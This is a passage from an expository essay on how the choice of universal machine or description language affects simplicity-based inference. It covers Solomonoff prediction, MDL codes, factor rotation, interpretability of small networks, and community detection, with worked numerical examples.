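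Larger counts give better estimates for one kind of machine, but they don't answer Goodman's objection. If we flip every bit after the second in all the outputs and relabel the groups to match, both rankings change in the same way, so the correlation between them stays the same. If the original rankings approach a common limit, so do the relabelled ones. The two kinds of machine are also similar, since both apply local rules to a row of binary cells that starts out almost uniform.

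So I take the correlation as evidence that the ranking of very short, simple strings isn't a quirk of Turing machines, which is useful to people who compare short strings. It doesn't identify a language that everyone should use.

### Starting from background knowledge

Nobody learns without prior knowledge, and Rathmanner and Hutter suggest taking this into account. We look for the shortest program that outputs the new data when it can also read everything we already know. If that knowledge includes an interpreter for some language, a program can use the language without containing the whole interpreter.

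Ebtekar and colleagues develop this into a full theory. They give the reference machine U an extra tape, called an oracle, which holds all the information available to the learner. One can think of it as a snapshot of the web. Simplicity then depends on what the learner can reach with a short instruction. For example, a sender can transmit *Hamlet* as the full text, as a compressed file, as a command that downloads it, or as the words "Text of Hamlet" if the recipient knows the play by heart.

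Write q for the contents of the oracle tape and M^q for the predictor that weights all programs by length and lets them read q. Let p be the program of some rival predictor, and let L be the code length that a predictor assigns to the data x. The main theorem states that

L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant

where MI^q(p : x) is the number of bits that access to p would save in describing x, for someone who already has q. The constant depends only on U. A rival can therefore beat M^q by more than the constant only if its program contains information about the data that the learner didn't have. A program with the test answers written into it would be one example. The paper also proves that no short program can create such information from nothing.

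This makes the choice of machine much less important. If a learner has access to a better machine than U, an interpreter for it is already in q, and the learner needs extra bits only to specify its address. But the theorem guarantees only that no rival available to the learner would do much better, not that the predictions will be good.

It also means that simplicity is not the same for everyone. Two learners with different libraries can find different shortest models of the same data, and the theorem supports both. Anyone claiming that the structure is a property of the world would need to show that it doesn't depend on whose library they used.

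How the library is arranged also matters. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. It is useless as background knowledge because the directions to a book are about as long as the book. If someone had put *Hamlet* on an altar and left most of the other books on ordinary shelves, the directions to *Hamlet* would be short. So a description of background knowledge has to include both its contents and how easy each item is to find. That ease again depends on a description language.

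Past success isn't enough to justify preferring green to grue, whether we point out that words like green have worked well or claim that evolution has given us suitable concepts. Ebtekar and colleagues show by counting that if every possible series of learning problems is equally likely, we can't learn anything about the next problem from the ones already solved.

They make the same point with imaginary creatures, each of which computes a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18 and survives a day only if it gives the right answer. Suppose the first generation contains all functions in equal proportions. After three days, the survivors have the right answers to the three inputs they have met, but only one in 19 would be right on a new input. Selection helps on new inputs only if some functions were more common to begin with. In nature, simple functions may well have been more common, because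 molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones. That would explain how creatures like us came to have a useful bias, but anyone who relies on this explanation already assumes that nature is regular in the ordinary sense and not in a grue-like one.

People could also agree to report all code lengths on one machine, much as they agree on units of length. This would make results comparable and stop anyone from choosing a machine to suit their conclusion, which I think is reason enough to do it. But agreeing on a machine wouldn't make its shortest models any more likely to be true.

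### Inferring the language from behaviour

For some purposes, we want the description language that a particular learner uses, and we can look for evidence of it in the learner's behavior. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT2C2*, tried this with people who were attempting to produce random sequences. Any remaining regularities would be a clue to how the people generated the sequences.

Romano and colleagues' language has two instructions, one to print a bit and one to repeat a block a given number of times. Printing 1001001001 bit by bit takes 10 units. "Print 100 three times, then print 1" takes 4.5, and "print 1, then repeat 'two 0s and a 1' three times" takes 3.8. The language can describe any string, but it isn't universal. For instance, it can't express a rule for the digits of π. They wanted this limitation because people don't notice when a string consists of the binary digits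 of π. It also lets a computer find a string's exact complexity quickly.

The 38 volunteers all had programming experience and knew the theory of randomness. Each produced four sequences of 120 key presses. After removing 14 very predictable sequences, Romano and colleagues found an average complexity of 48.4 for the human sequences, compared with 53.0 for a standard random number generator and 53.9 for atmospheric noise. They also built a predictor that picks the simplest continuation of the latest presses. It was correct 56.2 percent of the time for the human sequences and about 50 percent of the time for the other two.

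When they fitted the settings to each person, the figure rose to 58.1 percent. They fitted on the first 80 of the 120 presses in a sequence and tested on the last 80, so 40 presses were in both parts. This overlap could have inflated the result, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same procedure gave no significant improvement on the generator or the noise.

The experiment shows that a print-and-repeat language captures some human habits. It can't show that people think in this language, because Romano and colleagues didn't test it against languages with different instructions. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman (2016) compared languages in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, using experiments in which people learned rules about objects from examples. A rule that is short in one language may be long in another, so the languages made different predictions about which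 rules people would find easy. The best fit came from a rich set of logical operations that included statements about "all" or "some" objects. The smallest set that could express the same logic fit worse, which is another reason not to assume that the smallest language is the natural one.

This strategy makes the choice of language an empirical question, and it is the right strategy for predicting which concepts a given learner will form. But the answer is about that learner, and a different one might compress the same data in another language and form other concepts. The researcher also has to choose which candidate languages to compare, so even the best of them may match the learner poorly.

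### Asserting only what holds on every machine

The most cautious option is to use any universal machine but assert only what would be true on all of them. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) discusses a theory built on this rule. Müller defends the theory and McQueen criticizes it. In the theory, first-person states are more basic than the physical world. A universal machine supplies the probabilities for what an observer will experience next, and a statement counts as a prediction only if it holds on every universal machine. The machine has to stay the same as the data grow.

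This rule allows more conclusions than one might expect. The invariance theorem keeps the ratio between the probabilities that two universal machines give to a sequence within fixed limits, however long the sequence. By contrast, a fair coin and one that lands heads 51 percent of the time give 1,000 heads in a row probabilities that differ by a factor of about 400 million, and the factor grows with more heads. On every universal machine, the probability of another 1 also approaches certainty as a run of 1s gets longer.

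The rule doesn't give a number for how long the run has to be in any particular case, because that depends on the machine. Ebtekar and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter, note that for strings of any fixed length, one can distribute the probabilities arbitrarily by choosing the machine. McQueen and Müller compare this to approximations in physics that work when some quantity is small, though nobody has defined exactly how small. That may be acceptable for a theory about very long strings, but it is less help to someone choosing between two models on limited data.

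For an agent that acts, even unlimited data may not correct a bad choice of machine. Leike and Hutter's *Bad universal priors and notions of optimality* shows this for AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which uses a universal machine to weight all computable environments and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Given any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives most of the weight to environments where the first departure from the policy ends all reward permanently. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a small amount of reward from it. Because it never departs from the policy, it never sees the data that would contradict its prior, as someone who only predicts would.

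Leike and Hutter also considered comparing policies without using a reference machine to weight the environments. One policy would count as better than another only if it did at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. They proved that no policy is better than any other by this standard.

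## Checking whether agreement in predictions brings agreement in structure

Unlike an agent such as AIXI, someone who only predicts sees every observation, whatever they forecast. The choice of machine can therefore do only limited harm, and the limit follows from a few lines of algebra.

### What the choice of machine costs a predictor

A Bayesian mixture forecasts each symbol with a weighted average of the forecasts from a list of candidate predictors. Each candidate starts with a positive weight, and the starting weights add up to at most 1. After every symbol, a candidate's weight rises or falls according to the probability it gave to that symbol.

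Log loss measures a forecast by the code length of the symbol that occurred, which is -log2 p bits if the forecast gave that symbol probability p. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their losses add, and the total loss on a sequence x is -log2 of the probability assigned to x.

Let μ_i(x) be the probability that candidate i gives to x, and let w_i be its starting weight. No term in the weighted sum is negative, so the mixture M satisfies

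M(x) = w_1 μ_1(x) + w_2 μ_2(x) + ... ≥ w_i μ_i(x)

Taking -log2 of both sides gives

loss of M on x ≤ loss of candidate i on x + log2(1/w_i)

A candidate with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits on any sequence, however long. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) calls the extra loss the mixture's regret. The bound holds even if no candidate is true. In an example from *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018), every candidate treats the symbols as independent tosses of a biased coin, but each symbol depends on the one before. A candidate with the right long-run frequency may still predict fairly well, and the mixture will do almost as well.

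Solomonoff's predictor for a machine U gives a string x the probability that U, fed with coin tosses, produces an output beginning with x. If a c-bit interpreter lets U run V's programs, this probability is at least 2^(-c) times the probability on V. So V's predictor behaves like a candidate with weight 2^(-c), and switching from V to U adds at most c bits to the total loss.

With c = 1,000, the average extra loss over a million symbols is at most 0.001 bit, which means giving a typical symbol about 0.07 percent less probability. But the whole 1,000 bits may fall on the first thousand symbols, so that the user of U could do no better than guessing while the user of V got them all right with near certainty. If there are only a thousand symbols, the bound doesn't rule this out. The loss can also come late, for instance on a grue-like machine that starts flipping its output after the millionth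 bit.

### When forecasts converge

The regret bound limits total regret but guarantees little about the next forecast. For individual forecasts, Neth uses a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. If two predictors agree on which events have probability zero, each gives probability 1 to their forecasts eventually converging, both for the next symbol and for every event in the rest of the sequence. The predictors for any two universal machines meet this condition after they are rescaled so that their probabilities sum to 1. If a computable process generates the data, both predictors also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

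"With probability 1" still allows exceptions. A fair coin gives probability zero to every particular infinite sequence, so a theorem of this kind can fail on some of them. Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another one, and a sequence on which the forecasts of the two never converge. This corrected his own earlier paper, which had called all such predictors asymptotically equivalent. (His 2026 chapter states the result for each pair of predictors, which is more than the theorem it cites establishes.)

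This is compatible with the regret bound, because the difference between the two predictors' total losses can grow by half a bit, shrink by half a bit later, and keep alternating forever while staying within the bound. Neth points out that Bayesian convergence theorems in general have exceptions of this kind. They matter mainly to anyone claiming that all machines lead to the same forecasts on all data.

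### Neth's dilemma

In practice, nobody can run these predictors, because no algorithm computes their probabilities. Researchers usually run a computable approximation instead. Neth objects that these approximations may lose the convergence that made the choice of machine seem harmless.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor p, we can construct a sequence that p fails to learn. The sequence starts with 0, and each later symbol is 1 if p gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. This sequence is computable because an algorithm for p yields an algorithm for it, but p never gives any symbol after the first a probability above 1/2.

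Two approximations can fail to learn different sequences. Let F be the predictor that always treats the next symbol as a fair coin toss. Putnam's recipe, applied to F, produces the sequence 000..., which F never learns. Let H be a mixture that gives half its weight to F and half to "always 0". After ten 0s, H gives another 0 a probability of about 0.9995, while F still gives it 1/2. H's total loss on this sequence never exceeds 1 bit, while F loses 1 bit on every symbol. Before the first symbol, H gives probability 1/2 to the sequence 000..., and therefore to this permanent disagreement with F.

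Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that covers the general case. If one predictor gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to their predictions becoming as far apart as possible while both receive the same data. One could avoid this by accepting only approximations that rule out exactly the same things, but Neth replies that they would then all rule out some computable sequence from the start, and that Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid such assumptions.

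So a defender can't use convergence to answer the worry about language and then use approximation to answer the worry about computability. Particular pairs of predictors can still converge. If two teams build mixtures from the same finite list of candidates, with different positive weights, the regret bound holds in both directions and their forecasts merge. But someone has to check this for each pair, and the result depends on both teams assuming the same list of candidates.

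Calling a working method an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor is also not very informative. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method qualifies under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time.

### Does successful prediction vindicate short programs?

Solomonoff's predictors give more probability to data with short programs, and they converge to the truth whenever a computable process generates the data. People sometimes conclude that preferring simple explanations leads to the truth, which would justify Occam's razor and give us special reason to believe the shortest description.

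*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that this reasoning assumes its conclusion. The paper relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter about effective sources, which are sources whose probabilities an algorithm can approach from below. The theorem states that the Solomonoff predictors obtained from all universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all effective sources obtained from all effective choices of weights. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing starting weights. The predictors succeed because every effective source has positive weight, so the argument reduces to the claim that predictors which assume an effective source do well if the source is effective.

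The same convergence holds for any countable list of candidates with positive weights, even if the weights are unreasonable. If one very long program had half of the total weight, the mixture would still converge to whichever candidate generates the data.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* takes the opposite view. It assumes that our world is the output of a random program on a universal machine. Sources with short encodings then get exponentially more weight, which the post presents as a justification of Occam's razor. The deduction is sound, but its premise already includes a choice of machine. Sterkenburg adds that drawing the machine's input from other computable distributions instead of fair coin tosses can give the same class of predictors, but without the simple link between probability and length.

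Weighting by length can still help, because a candidate with a short program gets a large weight and therefore a small regret bound. Someone with good reason to expect the truth to be short in a particular language should use that language, but the convergence theorem cannot provide that reason.

The post also gives a reason for caution when inferring structure from such a predictor. The predictor weights each hypothesis by the chance that random code encodes it. Changing the machine changes the probabilities that the whole mixture gives to data by at most a constant factor, but it can change the hypotheses' weights by more than any constant factor.

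### Models that give the same probabilities

In the earlier example, machines A and B each gave a different model a head start, but with enough data model 2 won on both because it fitted better. If the two models had given the same probability to every possible set of observations, neither head start would ever have shrunk. So when two models always make the same predictions, the choice between them depends on the description language, however much data we collect.

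It is easy to find two models that make the same predictions but differ in structure. In the first, an urn holds one ball marked 0 and one marked 1. We repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another ball of the same number. After n draws with k 1s, the chance that the next ball is a 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2). In the second, we repeatedly toss a coin with sides marked 0 and 1, whose bias was chosen at random with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n tosses with k 1s, the chance of another 1 is also (k + 1)/(n + 2), so the two models give every sequence the same probability. Only the coin model explains the data by a hidden number, the bias, that was set before the first toss.

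Restricting the description language can remove the ambiguity. A predictor is exchangeable if it gives the same probability to any two sequences with the same numbers of 0s and 1s, as both of these models do. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that every exchangeable predictor is a weighted average over coins of fixed bias, and that the weights are unique. Two learners who describe their data in terms of coins and agree on all predictions must therefore agree on the weights. The theorem gives no reason, however, to describe the data in terms of coins rather than urns. Solomonoff's predictors also have no comparable breakdown into basic parts, as Sterkenburg notes.

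### Rotating factors

Psychologists have long worked with a case of this kind. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved factors, such as abilities. Each score is a sum of the factors, multiplied by numbers called loadings, plus noise that belongs to that test alone. Here are two accounts of the same four tests:

| Test | Account 1: general ability | Account 1: mathematical ability | Account 2: general ability | Account 2: verbal ability |
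|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Algebra | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

In each account the factors are independent and have variance 1, and each test's own noise has variance 0.75. To get the covariance of two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the products. For vocabulary and reading, account 1 gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and account 2 gives 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.25. Both accounts also give 0.15 for vocabulary and arithmetic, and 0.25 for arithmetic and algebra. Every test has variance 1 in both accounts, so their covariance matrices are identical.

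The covariance matrix is ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Λ is the table of loadings and Ψ holds the noise variances. Let Q be any matrix that rotates or reflects the axes without stretching them, so that QQᵀ is the identity. Replacing Λ by ΛQ changes the loadings but leaves the covariance unchanged, because ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. With two factors, every angle of rotation gives a table of loadings with the same covariance.

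If the factors and the noise follow normal distributions, the means and covariances determine the probability of every possible set of scores. Testing another million students would therefore improve the estimates of the covariances but would not help us choose between the accounts.

Analysts usually choose an angle that makes as many loadings as possible zero or close to it. This amounts to preferring tables that are short in a certain language. Here it rules out every angle except the two in the table, which tie. A language would break the tie if it already had a word for mathematical ability or for verbal ability, and the choice of angle would depend on which word it had.

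The accounts disagree less than they seem to. If f1 and f2 are the factors in account 1, those in account 2 are 0.6 f1 + 0.8 f2 and 0.8 f1 − 0.6 f2. Because such a short rule converts one set of factors into the other, the accounts agree in structure in the sense used so far. Both imply that two independent dimensions lie behind the four tests. The data can't support the further claim that one of those dimensions is a separate mathematical ability.

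Seeing how scores respond to an intervention might help decide between the accounts. Suppose a course raises both mathematics scores but doesn't change the verbal scores. In account 1, the course has changed one factor, while in account 2 it has raised general ability and lowered verbal ability by just enough to keep the verbal scores the same. Most people would take this as support for account 1, but only because they already expect a cause to act on one factor at a time.

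### Quine's rabbit

W. V. Quine made a more radical version of this point about language in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", and pointing won't help, because anyone who points at one points at the other. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one requires a translation of "the same as", and a linguist who prefers rabbit parts can translate that phrase as "belongs with". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still be incompatible.

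The adjustment works as it does in factor analysis, where changing the factors requires a matching change in the loadings. Quine held that there is no fact about which translation manual is right, which is a stronger claim than that evidence can't identify the right one. Rotated factors don't require the stronger conclusion. There may be a real mathematical ability, with its own causes, that test scores alone can't isolate. But saying that there is one makes a claim about those causes, which needs evidence about them as well as a good fit to the scores.

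### Is the split between model and noise stable?

So far the comparison has been between whole models. People who use compression to find structure also rely on the boundary between model and noise within a description. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), which traces the history of two-part descriptions, describes an early proposal that identified a string's structure with the class of strings its model can produce. Moving the boundary changes this class, and therefore changes which other strings count as the same kind.

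Sophistication is a measure of how much of a string belongs on the model side. In the version in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), we look at every set S that contains x and satisfies

K(S) + log2 |S| ≤ K(x) + c

where c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among these sets.

Take a string with K(x) = 1,000 and two candidate sets:

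| | Bits for the set | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Set B | 40 | 965 | 1,005 |

With an allowance of 4 bits, only A qualifies, and the string has 100 bits of structure. On a machine where B takes 39 bits, one bit fewer than before, and nothing else changes, B's total falls to 1,004 bits. B then qualifies, and the string has 39 bits of structure instead of 100.

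*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that, for some strings, such jumps in sophistication occur even when the allowance changes by only a constant. Changing the machine has much the same effect. If the change shifts every complexity by up to k bits, a set that met the condition with allowance c may need an allowance of c + 2k.

In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) describe two fundamental problems with existing measures of sophistication, and judge many of those measures unsound. They suggest that it may be impossible to quantify sophistication objectively. If any program can serve as a model, an additive constant might determine the result. The reference machine's own interpreter is then a model of x that takes x's shortest program as input and treats the whole string as noise, while a program that prints x treats it all as model. In both cases,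 the combined length of model and input exceeds K(x) by only a constant, so which extremes qualify depends on the machine and on how much excess length is allowed. Admitting only finite sets, or programs that halt on every input, excludes the interpreter but doesn't remove the jump in the table.

Coarse sophistication is a partial remedy that adds the allowance to the score instead of fixing it in advance. Each set S scores K(S) plus the number of bits by which its total exceeds K(x), which comes to 2K(S) + log2 |S| − K(x), and coarse sophistication is the lowest such score. In the example, A scores 100 and B scores 45, and on the second machine B scores 43. Shifting every complexity by at most k bits moves the score by at most 3k, which prevents large jumps in the number when k is small. It doesn't guarantee that the same set will score lowest, since two very different sets can have nearly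 equal scores. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) proposes a version with no allowance to set, though its construction still needs a suitable additive constant.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that strings of high sophistication exist, but by a theorem of Chaitin's, nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain limit. That limit is often only a few thousand bits, far less than the terabytes in a frontier AI model. Much apparent structure also disappears if the observer has unlimited computing power. When two fluids mix, they form elaborate patterns, but a short program with the laws of motion and the starting positions could reproduce them all. The paper therefore turns to observers with limited computing power. This is sensible for studying real learners, but the boundary between model and noise then also depends on how much computing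 power the observer has.

### Networks that behave alike

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a neural network, which they can't do with Quine's speakers. This extra data may still not give them a unique explanation. Méloux, Maniu, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

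They tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole, and then work out what each unit computes. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. With the first, they found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. With the second, they found several algorithms that matched the same network, and several places in the network where a single algorithm matched.

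XOR shows how this can happen. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two recipes agree on all four possible inputs but have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough. But that isn't enough to support a claim that the network really contains a certain algorithm. Their networks were tiny, and larger ones might allow fewer explanations, though this would need to be shown.

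Kumar, Clune, Lehman and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same pictures but were made in different ways. Each network draws one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning that point's colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site bred new ones from them. Kumar and colleagues trained others to reproduce those pictures, using ordinary gradient descent. Because every unit's output is a function of position, the researchers could display it as an image.

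The bred and trained networks produced matching pictures, but their units were organized differently. In the bred network that draws a skull, the units formed an orderly set of parts, and changing a single weight could alter a meaningful feature, such as the mouth. In the trained network, pieces of the same feature were spread across units that also did other things, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured, entangled representation. They suspect that large models have it too, but a comparison of a few pictures can't establish that.

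Their images are good evidence that the same output can come from very different internals, but they don't measure how long a rule would have to be to translate one set of units into the other. If the coordinates can be recovered from the first network's units, such a rule always exists, because it can recover them and run the second network on them. But that rule contains the whole second network. A rule is evidence of shared structure only if it is much shorter than the network it produces. For example, a rule that only reorders 100 units takes about 525 bits, far less than the thousands of weights that typically connect them.

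## Choosing a model class and a code in statistical practice

People who use MDL on real data replace the universal machine with a model class, such as all coins with a fixed bias, and a code that turns models and data into bits.

### Four choices

The model class comes first, because any structure that its models can't express will look like noise. Take 100 tosses that alternate between heads and tails. Half of them are heads, so if the class contains only coins with independent tosses, the fair coin gives the shortest description, which takes 100 bits. If the class also lets the chance of heads depend on the previous toss, a suitable code needs only about 12 bits.

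Next comes the precision of the parameters. After n tosses, the observed share of heads typically misses the coin's true bias by something like 1/√n, so only about √n different values are worth telling apart. Naming one of them takes log2 √n bits, which is half of log2 n. That is about 3.3 bits for 100 tosses and 6.6 bits for 10,000. For a well-behaved model with k parameters, the total is roughly

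-log2 p_θ̂(x) + (k/2) log2 n + C

where θ̂ stands for the parameter values that fit the data x best, and C stays bounded as n grows. C depends on the code, much as the additive constant in the invariance theorem depends on the machines.

If the class contains several models, the description must also specify which one is used. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give the example of choosing which of m variables to include in a regression. One code gives the number of included variables, k, and then identifies them, using log2(m + 1) + log2(m choose k) bits in total. With 100 candidates, a selection of 3 variables takes 24 bits and a selection of 50 takes 103. Another code uses one bit per candidate to mark it as included or excluded, so every selection takes 100 bits. The choice of code therefore changes the comparison between 3 variables and 50 by 79 bits.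 Grünwald and Roos add that an analyst can prefer small selections without believing that only a few variables matter, hoping that a few will be enough to predict well.

The last choice is how to encode the data when a model has adjustable parameters. Ideally, the code length for every data set would match the one given by the parameter values that fit it best. Grünwald explains that no code can do this, because if every possible data set gets the probability that its own best-fitting parameters give it, the probabilities add up to more than 1. A universal code comes close to the ideal on all data. Despite the name, it doesn't involve a universal machine. Four universal codes are common.

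In a two-part code, the first part now names a parameter value from a list with probabilities w(θ):

L(x) = min over θ of [-log2 w(θ) - log2 p_θ(x)]

A Bayesian mixture works as before, but with a prior density w over all parameter values in place of a list of weights:

L(x) = -log2 ∫ p_θ(x) w(θ) dθ

Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) starts from the best-fitting probabilities and divides them by their sum over all possible data sets y, so that they add up to 1:

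L(x) = -log2 p_θ̂(x)(x) + log2 Σ p_θ̂(y)(y)

The last term is the same for all data of a given size, and Grünwald and Roos call it the model complexity. No other code has a smaller worst-case excess over the code length given by the best-fitting parameters.

A prequential code predicts one observation at a time, with parameters θ̌ estimated from the earlier observations:

L(x) = -Σ log2 p_θ̌(x_1, ..., x_(i-1))(x_i)

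The decoder can repeat each estimate, so the sender never has to transmit a parameter. The code length is the total log loss of the forecasts, so comparing models by code length means comparing how well each would have predicted the data as they came in.

### Is the coin biased?

Suppose a coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses. We compare a fair coin with the class of all coins of fixed bias, using several codes for that class:

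| Code | 61 heads in 100 tosses | 600 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100.0 bits | 1,000.0 bits |
| Bayesian mixture with uniform prior | 99.5 | 975.6 |
| Prequential, predicting heads with probability (k + ½)/(n + 1) | 100.1 | 976.3 |
| Normalized maximum likelihood | 100.2 | 976.3 |
| Two-part code that sends the number of heads | 103.1 | 980.9 |

For the 100 tosses, a coin with bias 0.61 gives a code length of 96.5 bits, to which each code adds a different amount. The sum in the NML formula is about 13.2, and its base-2 logarithm adds 3.7 bits. The two-part code adds log2 101, or 6.7 bits, to specify which of the 101 possible counts occurred. Only the mixture's total is below the 100 bits that a fair coin gives, so it is the only one of the four codes whose user will call the coin biased rather than fair.

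Small changes to these codes also change the conclusion. If the prequential forecaster uses (k + 1)/(n + 2), the rule from the urn example, its code length is 99.5 bits, the same as the mixture's, and the coin counts as biased.

The two-part code is wasteful because, after stating the number of heads, it still reserves codewords for sequences with other counts. Numbering only the sequences with 61 heads would reduce the total to 99.5 bits. The code also states the bias more precisely than 100 tosses justify. If we allow only the nine biases 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the total is 99.7 bits, which is less than the 100 bits a fair-coin code takes, so we would conclude that the coin is biased. If we allow the ten biases 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, the total is 100.3 bits, and we would conclude that the coin is fair.

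With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, all four codes for a biased coin in the table are shorter than the code for a fair coin, by between 19 and 24 bits. The gap between the longest and shortest of these four has grown only from 3.6 to 5.3 bits, while the evidence against a fair coin has grown much faster.

### What the theory settles and what it leaves open

By Grünwald and Roos's account, Rissanen regarded NML with no extra weights as the purest form of MDL. It removes the need to choose a grid or a prior, and it gives the same code length whether we describe a coin by its probability of heads or by its odds. (A prior that is uniform over one of these isn't uniform over the other.)

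The gain matters in practice for learning Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which variables depend directly on which others. People often learn these networks from data with a Bayesian score, but Grünwald and Roos report that such scores can fail when the prior suits the data badly. NML-based scores came very close to those of a Bayesian method with its prior adapted to the data. Roos helped develop some of the NML-based scores, but the experiments cover both simulated and real data.

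However, NML doesn't determine the model class or the code for naming models, and it doesn't exist for many common classes. Suppose we model measurements as normally distributed with known variance and unknown mean. Doubling the range of allowed means adds one bit to the model complexity, so the complexity is infinite if the range is unlimited. We could limit the range, but the right limits are rarely clear.

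Instead, one can multiply the likelihood by a luckiness function v(θ), which is larger for some parameter values than for others:

L(x) = -log2 max over θ of [p_θ(x) v(θ)] + log2 Σ max over θ of [p_θ(y) v(θ)]

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. If the luckiness function v is a bell curve centred on zero, an analyst whose data average close to zero is lucky and gets a short code. With other data, the analyst may need a larger sample to get good results. A luckiness function resembles a prior, but it needn't add up to 1 or express a belief. Grünwald and Roos recommend a constant v where it works. Otherwise, they recommend setting aside the first few observations and basing v on them. They accept that the choice often has a subjective element.

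*Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) points out that a complexity measure based on this code changes with the user's luckiness function. To address this, the paper considers a family of such functions and selects among them by an optimality criterion. This leaves the user less freedom, though someone still has to choose the family and the criterion.

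### Communities in networks

People who divide a network into communities often use methods that never mention a code. Modularity maximization looks for groups with many more internal links than chance would produce. Infomap looks for groups that allow a short description of a random walk through the network. Peixoto and Kirkley (2022), in *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, show how to find a probability model behind any such method. If W(A, b) is the score that the method gives to network A with division b, they define

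P(A, b) = e^(βW(A, b)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β puts more weight on high scores. For any given network, the most probable division is the one with the highest score, which is the one the method would choose. The negative logarithm of P is then a code length for the network and its division together. For large networks, this comes to roughly the logarithm of the number of network-and-division pairs with the same score. A high score is therefore good evidence of communities only if few pairs reach it.

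The models behind modularity and Infomap strongly favour groups of equal size and density. Infomap also favours a typical group size that doesn't depend on network size, so the number of groups it finds grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In a network with E links, standard modularity tends to merge groups when there are more than about √(2E) of them, but it also finds groups in random networks.

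The method doesn't fully determine the model. Multiplying P by any factor that depends only on the network changes the code length but not which division is best. Peixoto and Kirkley use this freedom to account for the number of links in the network and at each node. They apply such refinements to all the methods, which makes the comparison fair, but the code lengths still depend on the analysts' choices as well as the method.

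Peixoto and Kirkley compared modularity and Infomap with stochastic block models, in which the probability of a link depends on the groups of the two nodes it joins, on 509 real networks. The best block model gave a shorter description than modularity in at least 96 percent of the networks, and did even better against Infomap. In many networks, the modularity and Infomap descriptions were longer than one that treated the links as completely random, so chance explained the links better than the groups did.

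The exceptions show that code length and structure can vary separately. In a network of high-school friendships, modularity gave a code length of 4,623 nats and the best block model 4,637 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The code lengths differed by only 0.3 percent, but the methods divided the students into substantially different groups, with a similarity of 0.65 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance. The difference of 14 nats, or about 20 bits, would normally be enough to clearly favour modularity, but Peixoto and Kirkley used approximations that slightly favour it, so it is uncertain which code is shorter. In a network of American college football teams, Infomap gave the shorter code by 254 nats, yet the two divisions were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.94.

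*Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* cites a "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that a method can do better on some networks only by doing worse on others. Peixoto and Kirkley reply that the theorem averages over every pairing of a network with a division, and that in nearly all of these the division is unrelated to the links. For networks with real structure, the regret bound for mixtures applies, so a broad mixture does nearly as well as any component whose weight isn't tiny. Their hierarchical block model behaves this way. It recovered the correct groups as well as modularity did on networks generated by modularity's own model, while modularity's accuracy fell towards zero on networks generated by the block model.

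This is a good reason to prefer the broader language, though it doesn't show that networks consist of blocks. Modularity and Infomap amount to restricted block models, so the comparison included no method based on a very different kind of structure, such as links that depend on distance. The comparison does undermine the idea that a method without an explicit model is more neutral. *Do we need to believe in generative models?* likewise argues that a method with hidden assumptions has no advantage unless those assumptions are more realistic.

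### Patterns and causes

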